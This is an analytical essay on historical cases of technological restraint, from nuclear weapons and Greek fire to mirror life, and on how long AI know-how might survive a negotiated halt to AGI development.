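AI Impacts, a research organisation that Katja Grace co-founded, studies "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but didn't pursue it, because of harms that would mostly fall on other people. The researchers gather possible cases, pick a promising one, and work out how much value people gave up and why.

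AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three technologies on which Jeffrey Heninger has completed case studies. Geoengineering, here meaning the release of reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Each year, restrictions on nuclear power cost some countries $1–10 billion and cause 1,000–10,000 deaths there. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts puts the loss at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

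AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from these cases that social norms can be very powerful when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would have risked its whole business, not just a fine. It also concludes that regulators have lopsided incentives, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

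Limits on use can also slow development. At first, nuclear plants got cheaper by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply. The high costs discouraged further construction. This might happen less with AI, because a company can improve a model in private without selling it.

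AI Impacts' main doubt is whether anyone could have collected the trillions of dollars at stake. A vaccine maker wouldn't have earned much more by finishing two months earlier, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which power companies can't charge for. If no one could have collected the trillions, these cases aren't examples of people resisting an incentive that large.

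Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has assembled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. It includes his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to AGI. Many of the cases still need proper investigation. His essay in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) gives examples with very different causes. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

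Maas doesn't think his list justifies much optimism about restraining AI. Past restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

### Restraint or poor economics

Many apparent cases of restraint may be technologies that didn't work well enough. Maas's essay includes electric cars as an example, which it says were as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s but declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. The obvious alternative explanation is that early electric cars had heavy batteries and a short range. They became serious competitors again only after decades of improvement in lithium-ion cells.

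Culture and engineering are hard to separate here. People associated electric cars with women partly because the cars suited short trips and didn't need cranking by hand, and more sales might have paid for better batteries. But a change in fashion seems unlikely to have closed such a large technical gap. A manufacturer who ignored the fashion and kept making electric cars in 1920 would probably have lost money, so the case is poor evidence that people can resist a valuable technology.

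We can also ask whether someone who developed the other technologies on the list anyway would have gained. Probably no one would have gained from developing nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments abandoned partly because of their cost. Maas warns against applying this test too freely, though, because people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never viable. The five cases below involve technologies that clearly work or that experts think probably could.

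### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons give a country a stronger deterrent than any conventional weapon can, although protection by a nuclear-armed ally is a partial substitute. Building them requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, and inspectors can watch the plants that produce them.

Maas reports that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so 71% to 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. In the 1960s, many analysts had expected every country that could build the bomb to do so. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely attributes this restraint to deliberate diplomacy, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He adds that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen by more than 80%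 since 1986.

The record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is impressive, but a similar record with AGI would be a failure, because preventing AGI requires that no one build it. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. If each of ten countries independently had a 75% chance of giving up its programme, there would be a less than 6% chance that all ten did.

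The case is also weak evidence about whether people can prevent an invention, because no government tried to prevent this one. Leo Szilard and other physicists kept some of their results out of journals during the war, but they did it to hold back Germany. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it is unclear when, or even whether, anyone would have built the bomb if the United States hadn't done so during the war. The project was enormously expensive, so a long delay is plausible. It is much less plausible that nobody would ever have built the bomb, because Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had all started their own research.

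### Biological weapons

Biological weapons offer a smaller reward. They act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and a country with nuclear weapons already has a stronger deterrent. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax and smallpox, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 an anthrax leak killed at least 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

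Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was easy partly because it has no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look very much like one that makes vaccines. The ingredients for such weapons aren't scarce either. A treaty on AGI with inspectors and a register of chips should be harder to cheat on.

The Soviet programme is more worrying for plans that rely on informants. If 20,000 people worked on it for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, it had one senior defector in 300,000 person-years, whereas the earlier calculation for a secret AI project used a 1% chance per person per year of informing. Most staff knew only part of the truth and few could travel abroad, but a government hiding an AI project could arrange the same conditions.

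### Human cloning and gene editing

After researchers in Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, many people expected a cloned human to follow, but there is still no confirmed case. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf revisits predictions that *Wired* magazine published between 1997 and 2002. A 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months, and the president of one cloning company thought it had already happened because it was "too bloody easy".

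Karpf argues that the predictions relied on a mistaken picture of lone geniuses who ignore the rules. It took 277 attempts to produce Dolly. A university team trying to clone a person would have to deceive its ethics board for years, and everyone on the team would risk their career for an experiment that would probably fail. Governments had also cut off public funding, which pays for most research of this kind. A well-funded AI company doesn't need public grants, but the threat of prison could still deter the employees it depends on.

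The reward for cloning was also small. A few rich people may want clones of themselves or of a dead child, but most people who need help to have children can use other treatments. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the benefit. Barnett and colleagues use this point to argue that cloning isn't a real counterexample to inevitability, and add that it has been feasible for only about one human generation.

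In gene editing, by contrast, the norm against creating babies from edited embryos failed to prevent the first attempt. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison, which probably deterred others. Punishing violators afterward can protect a norm when each violation harms only a few people, but it would be little use against a first AGI that its developer could not control.

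### Geoengineering

Geoengineering comes closest to a case where people passed up a large economic gain. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and that a large country acting alone would gain around $10 billion a year after costs, which is at most 1% of the estimated global benefit. The alternative, cutting emissions fast enough, would cost far more.

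Opponents stopped geoengineering at an early stage. Until 2006, a taboo among climate scientists kept the number of papers on it to one or two a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Researchers proposed two outdoor experiments after 2010, but environmental groups campaigned against them, and neither had taken place by March 2023. Without experiments, governments don't know enough about the risks to go ahead, and opponents can cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to allow experiments.

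The restraint looks less impressive because countries lose little by waiting until warming becomes more harmful. The particles would cool the planet within months or a few years. Other countries could easily see a programme large enough to matter, but they couldn't block it by controlling a scarce ingredient. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a tiny American company, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. The Mexican government responded with plans for a ban. The release was far too small to affect the climate, but it shows that a norm among scientists does little to restrain outsiders.

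### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally attack bacteria couldn't infect it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Of all the cases, this case most closely resembles the fear about AGI.

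Nobody is known to be trying to create mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists who warned publicly about it had worked towards creating it before deciding against it. They called for a moratorium until there is "compelling evidence for reassurance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. So some researchers gave up an ambitious goal, without any law requiring it, because of an argument about a catastrophe that had never happened.

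Scientists who hold back from making mirror bacteria don't have to give up much. As the biochemist Sebastian Oehm explains in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. Drug developers can make the molecules without making the bacteria. AI developers can't separate the useful from the dangerous as cleanly, because the training that makes a model better at useful work usually makes it more capable in general.

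The restraint is also untested, because experts think a mirror cell is still 10–30 years away. The hardest questions will come sooner, such as whether to allow a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins. Some scientists want one for manufacturing, while others think it is too close to a living cell. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous, partly because several common antibiotics should still work on them. Kalra and colleagues expect that anyone who abandons the restraint may share such doubts or want a weapon, and that there would be few reliable early warning signs.

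### The cases compared with AGI

| Technology | Reward to one defector | Substitute | Can others see cheating? | Scarce input | What restraint achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Protection by an ally | Often, at fuel plants | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Limited the spread, not the invention |
| Biological weapons | Modest | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | None | Ended many programmes but missed the largest |
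| Human cloning and gene editing | Small or slow | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Usually after a birth | Skilled teams | No known clones, but at least two edited babies |
| Geoengineering | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | Yes, at useful scale | None | Blocked experiments and use |
| Mirror life | Small | Mirror molecules | Rarely | Specialist skills, for now | Researchers dropped the goal, but nobody could reach it yet |
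| AGI | Enormous, with profits along the way | Weaker AI and human workers | Large training runs, yes; research and small clusters, hardly | Advanced AI chips | No halt so far |

AGI most resembles nuclear weapons, because both offer a very large reward and depend on an input that inspectors can count. But nuclear material has stayed scarce, and a bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium (the Nagasaki bomb contained about six), while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can lose the option of restraint, and considers preserving it with a regime like the one in the draft treaty.

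Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this the test for any agreement between the United States and China. A nuclear power that discovers a rival's secret bombs can still deter an attack with its own, whereas a country may have only months to restart its AGI work after discovering a rival's secret project.

### Whether restraint needs substitutes or slow rewards

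Barnett and colleagues say that a technology is easy to hold back when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. With cloning, the reward would have come too slowly to matter. They regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because nothing else could replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop the spread.

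The cases in the table fit this account fairly well, except for challenge trials. A faster vaccine had no good substitute during the pandemic, and the benefit would have come within months. Geoengineering is also a partial exception, because the alternative costs much more. In both cases, whoever took the risk would have received only a small part of the benefit. Restraint can therefore hold even when there is no good substitute and the reward would come quickly, if most of the gains go to other people.

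That correction barely strengthens the case for restraining AGI. A company that built AGI could sell the system's work, and a government could use it against rivals, so both would expect to keep much of the gain. None of the five cases contradicts Barnett and colleagues' broader conclusion that people can't forgo a technology that gives its adopters quick and overwhelming advantages.

It survives partly because hardly anything has tested it. Their other examples are the printing press, which Catholic monarchs tried to control, industrial machinery, which Britain banned from export, and strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. All three already existed when governments acted. These failures are good evidence that a valuable invention is hard to contain, but a halt to AGI would have to prevent the invention, so there would be no existing machine whose designs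 smugglers could copy.

Lovely draws the opposite lesson from much of the same history. He points out that governments care about employment, stability and democracy as well as profit, and that rivals have agreed to ban militarily useful weapons, including blinding lasers and weather modification. He also thinks regulating AGI is in many ways easier than ending the use of fossil fuels, because fossil fuels supply 82% of the world's energy and nobody yet depends on AGI.

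The comparison with fossil fuels is right about dependence, since a halt to AGI development would let people keep the AI they already use. But climate policy can partly succeed, because cutting emissions in half prevents a lot of damage, while stopping half of the world's AGI projects might delay AGI only slightly. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that Lovely also uses as an example, fits Barnett and colleagues' account too, because manufacturers had developed substitutes for the banned chemicals.

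The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Lovely concedes that if humanity lasts for many millennia, nobody can know that it won't eventually build AGI, but says what matters is whether this takes five, 20 or 100 years. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. The two sides disagree mainly about how long a delay could last, and the precedents are more informative about that than about whether AGI will eventually be built.

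### How much a few cases can prove

The answer depends heavily on which cases count as similar to AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

for the chance of success next time after s successes in n cases. If success means that nobody did the forbidden thing, then restraint has held for cloning, large-scale geoengineering and mirror life, and failed for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and gene editing. Three successes out of six give 50%. If only technologies with a very large reward for one defector count, nuclear weapons are the only case left, and the rule gives 33%. If all of Maas's 160 candidates counted as successes, it would give 99%, which is meaningless because he chose them for showing delay or restraint. Barnett and colleagues' examples have the opposite bias.

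The nuclear comparison can support different conclusions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on the years just after 1945, when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and some influential Americans considered giving up the US nuclear monopoly. Those plans failed, but they suggest that a shock can briefly lead people to consider radical agreements, a possibility that forecasts based only on ordinary years would miss.

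The histories of restraint are also short. Suppose human cloning has been feasible for 30 years and the chance of someone doing it is the same each year. Even if that chance were 5%, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no human clones in all that time. The record is therefore compatible with a norm against it that will probably fail within a few decades, as the hazard-rate model predicts.

Some of the most relevant evidence is missing. Maas notes that people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, while a technology that officials considered and dropped may leave no public record. This makes restraint look rarer than it is. Secrecy can also hide failures. In 1985, biological weapons would have looked like a success for arms control, and some of today's apparent successes may look worse once the archives open.

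### How far each case moves the odds

The table below gives rough judgements of how much each case should change the odds that a halt would last if the United States and China both seriously attempted one. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a factor of 1.2 raises an even chance to about 55%, and a factor of 0.8 lowers it to about 44%.

| Case | Halt lasts ten years | Halt lasts 50 years | Main reason |
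|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | × 1.2 | × 0.7 | Rivals cooperated on inspections, but new countries still got the bomb |
| Biological weapons | × 0.9 | × 0.8 | A founding signatory cheated on a huge scale |
| Cloning and gene editing | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | Norms and careers deterred nearly everyone, but the reward was small |
| Geoengineering | × 1.2 | × 1.1 | Opponents blocked research early, but waiting was cheap |
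| Mirror life | × 1.1 | × 1 | Researchers stopped because of a predicted danger, but nothing has tested them yet |
| All five | × 1.6 | × 0.7 | |

The factors are all fairly close to one because each case differs from AGI in some important way. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a serious halt would last ten years should raise that to about 61%, and someone who saw a 20% chance that it would last 50 years should lower that to about 14%. Counting only the two kinds of weapon would lower that 20% to 12%, while counting only the other three cases would raise it to 23%. The precedents should therefore change most people's estimates for a long halt by less than ten percentage points, so those estimates have to rest mainly on how chips, methods and inspections would work for AI.

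## Whether AI know-how could be forgotten

A halt to AI development could continue even after people wanted to end it, if they had forgotten how to build advanced AI. Technologies have disappeared when the few people who understood them died or retired, when nobody had written down important details, when a factory or supplier closed, or when secrecy limited the number of experts. These causes often occur together, since closing a factory also scatters its staff.

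Whether AI know-how could be forgotten depends largely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by practice and contact and never fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge is lost once nobody practises it, even if libraries keep the explicit knowledge for centuries.

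### Greek fire and Japanese guns

The Byzantine Empire began using Greek fire in the 670s. Crews sprayed the burning liquid from tubes on their ships, and it stayed alight on water. The recipe was a state secret, and nobody today knows exactly what it was, though most historians think it was petroleum mixed with resin. The weapon also needed pumps, trained crews and a supply of oil. In the early ninth century Bulgarian forces captured 36 of the tubes and a stock of the liquid, but apparently couldn't use them.

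People never recovered the recipe for Greek fire, but they eventually developed weapons that did the same thing. Armies had flamethrowers by the First World War, and napalm is probably quite similar to the original liquid. In 2002 a team led by the historian John Haldon built a working replica that threw flames about 15 metres. The gap still lasted for centuries, so forgetting can cause a very long delay when nobody is trying hard to recover what was lost.

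Japan's guns are a more doubtful example. Japanese smiths copied Portuguese muskets after 1543 and soon made them in great numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) says the country then went back to the sword for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns. Later historians have corrected much of this. The shoguns restricted gunmaking but never abolished guns, and regional lords kept muskets in their armouries. The historian David Howell found that farmers also owned a great many guns, which they used to protect their crops from wild animals.

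Japanese guns stopped improving, mainly because the country was at peace, but gunmaking skills survived because people had a peaceful use for them. Many AI skills would survive a halt for the same reason if companies could keep running and adapting existing models.

### Tasmania and the number of learners

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians had lost skills their ancestors had. At one site the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 to 15:1 over 3,000 years, and bone tools then vanished from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

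Henrich explains the loss with a model in which N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary, and β measures how widely. A few lucky learners do better than the person they copied. Under the distribution Henrich assumes, the best of N people exceeds the average by β ln N, so average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

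where 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the distribution. Skill declines if this is negative, which happens when N is below

N* = e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>.

Keeping a skill going takes about 600 learners if α is seven times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people learning a given skill, so on these figures its people would have kept the easier skill and slowly lost the harder one. That fits the evidence that their stone tools improved slightly while their bone tools disappeared.

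Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject Henrich's model, which links population size to skill, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). The link disappears if people copy whatever is most common or learn only from their parents, and several field studies suggest that parents do most of the teaching in small societies. Henrich had allowed for some learning from parents, which slows the change in skill without moving the population threshold, but his result still depends on learners sometimes copying the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues add that a community can make up for losing its most gifted members by practising more.

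Tests of the idea have given mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger ones had more varied and complex tools. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which paper plane designs improved over successive rounds when participants saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. The paper also cites an archaeological review which found that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but still made more complex things, such as clothes and canoes.

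Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his model gives only limited reason to expect people to forget AI. A fall from 10,000 practitioners to 100 would nearly halve the difficulty of the hardest skill they could sustain, from an α/β of 9.8 to 5.2. But developers can copy a program exactly, which no toolmaker could do with a bone point, so α is close to zero for much of their work and the model applies only to what they can't put in a file.

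### Fogbank

A modern government can also lose a skill. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the American W76 nuclear warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, started a programme that needed more of it. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, the agency had kept few records from the 1980s, almost all the expert staff had left, and workers had dismantled the production plant except for a small pilot facility.

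The agency rebuilt the process from historical records, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The new material was purer than the old, but the warhead depended on an impurity in the old material, so engineers had to change the process to put it back. Records can describe everything workers thought important and still leave out something that made the product work.

The NNSA denies that it forgot anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the usual difficulties of starting a complex production line, though it conceded that retirements had made the job harder. The Center reads the auditors' report as evidence of bad management. The agency opened the new plant about a year late and for a time stopped funding work at the pilot facility, where staff could have relearned the process.

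Both explanations are probably partly right, and the loss does not look large under either. The problems delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production. The organisation badly wanted the lost material and had money and some records, and production succeeded in 2008, about eight years after the programme began.

### Uninventing the bomb

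MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented is only partly true. In their view, if design work stopped and the last designers had nobody to teach, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

Their evidence begins with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, reports that by early 1943 the physics was largely in place, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for about 40 people. Within three years its technical staff had grown to around 3,000, because engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple turned out to be hard.

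American nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi in interviews that even the best computer programs couldn't replace experience. A newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and in the late 1980s the country had only about 50 to 70 good designers. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

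Countries that built the atomic bomb after the United States also found it hard to copy, even though the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

| Country | Years of work | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 years |
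| France | 1955–1960 | 5 years |
| China | 1955–1964 | 9 years |

Iraq bought much of the equipment and had ample computing power, but it had no nuclear bomb in 1991, about 15 years after it started trying to build one. Inspectors thought its main weakness was a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its most promising source of plutonium.

The timings are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. All four followers succeeded at their first test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the skill was almost impossible to recreate. The designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests.

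MacKenzie gives three more reasons for caution. Later generations would know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not know. They could learn related skills from the nuclear power industry and from work on conventional explosives. And a group that wanted only a crude bomb might need much less skill, though experts disagree about how much less.

The evidence suggests that rebuilding a nuclear arsenal would take several years longer if the skills had been lost. MacKenzie thinks this could be enough for intelligence agencies to notice the attempt in time. He and Spinardi point out in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that American intelligence could monitor even South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail.

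Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from designers to the whole system of materials, skills and institutions that produces nuclear weapons. On this view, disarmament is hardest to reverse when governments dismantle that system instead of waiting for its experts to retire.

### Discoveries that governments keep secret

A government might also try to stop knowledge from spreading. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met communicate securely, because anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the matching private key can read. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret until 1997.

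By then the methods had been public for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with essentially Williamson's method, and three other researchers published a version of Cocks's method in 1977. Secrecy had kept the results from the public for two to six years. GCHQ never forgot them, so even perfect secrecy would have limited the knowledge to a few people without destroying it.

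American officials faced a similar problem in 2026. In December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had made much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

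It is unclear how far the companies complied. In their joint statement of 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The GCHQ case and the reports support her argument. VandeHei names Google as a third company making this kind of progress, though to a lesser extent, so several groups were already close to the same results. Everyone else could also learn from the NSA's public warning about encryption that week that the problem might be solvable, much as every government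 learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

Secrecy might still gain time. If rivals are four to seven months behind, as most measurements of AI models suggest, a discovery that depends on having the best model could stay secret for about that long. A halt that also stopped the rivals would extend that period, but the halt would then account for most of the delay.

### How long each part of AI know-how would last

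AI know-how ranges from published equations to skill in handling machines in chip factories, and some parts would last much longer than others. The table gives rough judgements, assuming that civilisation survives and nobody uses the know-how.

| Part | Who or what holds it | How fast it would decay | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Many thousands of copies worldwide | Hardly at all for centuries | None needed |
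| Code | Many thousands of copies | Stops running on new machines in 5–20 years | Months to two years |
| Open weights | Thousands of copies of popular models, fewer of the largest | Decades, if nobody makes new copies | A new training run, if every copy disappeared |
| Craft of large training runs | Probably a few thousand people | Rusty after 5–10 years, gone after about 40 | 5–10 years |
| Advanced chip fabrication | A handful of firms and their suppliers | 5–10 years after production stops | 10–20 years |

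The central ideas of AI are the least likely to be forgotten. The paper that introduced the transformer is a few pages long, and textbooks, lectures and later papers all explain it. Destroying every copy would take a worldwide campaign against libraries and private computers, and thousands of people could still write out the main equations from memory. The newest methods would be easier to lose, because leading companies now publish much less and far fewer places have a record of them.

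Code can survive intact and still stop working, because it relies on other programs and on particular chips. After a decade or two without maintenance, it probably wouldn't run on a new machine. Engineers could repair it if they had the original, though the work would be tedious. In 2020, GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, stored a copy of its active public projects in an Arctic mine, on film designed to last 1,000 years.

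Weights are large files with no printed version. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so one ordinary hard drive can hold the whole model. But drives fail, and owners throw them away. Suppose people hold 10,000 copies of a model, and each copy independently has a 10% chance of surviving any given decade. After 30 years, about ten copies would be left, and the chance that none survived would be less than 0.01%. That chance would rise to 37% after 40 years and 90% after 50.

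That case is pessimistic, because anyone who values a model can copy it in hours. A government that ordered the weights deleted would have to find every owner, and a single archivist could undo its work by keeping a copy.

Managing large training runs is the part of AI know-how most like bomb design, because staff learn much of it from colleagues and from runs that went wrong. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Staff have to decide which faults matter, whether a sudden rise in the loss will correct itself, and when a result from a small experiment will hold in a large run.

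AI developers leave a fuller record of their work than bomb designers do. Training runs produce logs automatically, and in 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training a 175-billion-parameter model. Companies could destroy their logs or lock them away during a halt, but if the logs remained available, later engineers would have far more information than the NNSA had when it tried to remake Fogbank.

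The estimate of five to ten years to rebuild the know-how comes from two comparisons. Developers took six years to get from the transformer in 2017 to the release of GPT-4 in 2023, with no earlier example to follow, and the countries that copied the atomic bomb took four to nine years. A later generation would know that large training runs work and roughly how to do them, so the lower end of the estimate seems more likely if chips were available.

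Chip fabrication would take longest to restore, because it depends on so many specialised suppliers. If ASML and its suppliers closed, the designs of its machines would survive on paper, but new staff would have to relearn thousands of separate manufacturing skills, any of which could involve a surprise like the impurity in Fogbank. ASML needed more than two decades to develop these skills the first time. But a ban on AGI wouldn't close these factories, because phones, cars and ordinary computers need advanced chips too. The skills would disappear only if governments dismantled the industry or a catastrophe destroyed it.

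### Whether existing models could teach the craft

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on tacit knowledge existing only in people, who retire and die. Trained models weaken that premise. A model that practises programming through reinforcement learning acquires a skill that nobody wrote down as instructions, but the skill is stored in its parameters, which anyone can copy. A saved model will be as good at the task in 50 years as it was when it was saved, provided someone can still run it.

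Models already do some AI research, and Davidson estimated that their work had made it about twice as fast. If models gave the same help to people relearning the craft, eight years of rebuilding would take four. The learners could also check the models' advice. They could cheaply train a small model and measure its loss on unseen text, whereas a bomb designer would need a nuclear test to check a design.

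Surviving AI models could help people recover lost know-how only to a limited extent. The models most likely to survive are open-weight ones, whose developers may never have had access to the leading companies' private logs, so the models might contain the general method but not the details needed at the largest scale. Small experiments wouldn't reveal every error, since some methods work in small runs but fail in large ones. A model can describe how to polish a mirror for a chipmaking machine, but people would still have to build the workshop and learn to do the polishing.

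The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, and people could learn how to build AI from them. A government that wanted this knowledge to be forgotten would also have to delete the models, which would make a halt much less attractive to everyone who relied on them.

### What a long halt could erase

In the first ten years of a halt, people would forget very little. Most of today's practitioners would still be of working age, and many would have kept related skills by running existing models. If governments lifted the ban then, companies might need a year or two to reassemble their teams, and finding investors could take as long.

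After a halt of about 40 years, nobody with experience of a frontier training run would still be working. A restart could then take five to ten years longer than it would have with experienced staff, or perhaps two to five years longer if people could use old models to help. Cheaper computing might offset part of that delay if ordinary chips had kept improving during the halt. A halt that also dismantled advanced chip factories for a generation could add another decade or two.

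None of these losses would be permanent as long as people still wanted to build large models and remembered that they had worked. Only a collapse that destroyed libraries, electronics and technical education together could plausibly make people forget the basic ideas.

Lost skill would do more to strengthen a halt while it lasted. A secret project could steal files quickly, but to regain the skill it would have to recruit ageing experts or spend years learning by trial and error. Each extra year would give informants and inspectors another chance to find it.
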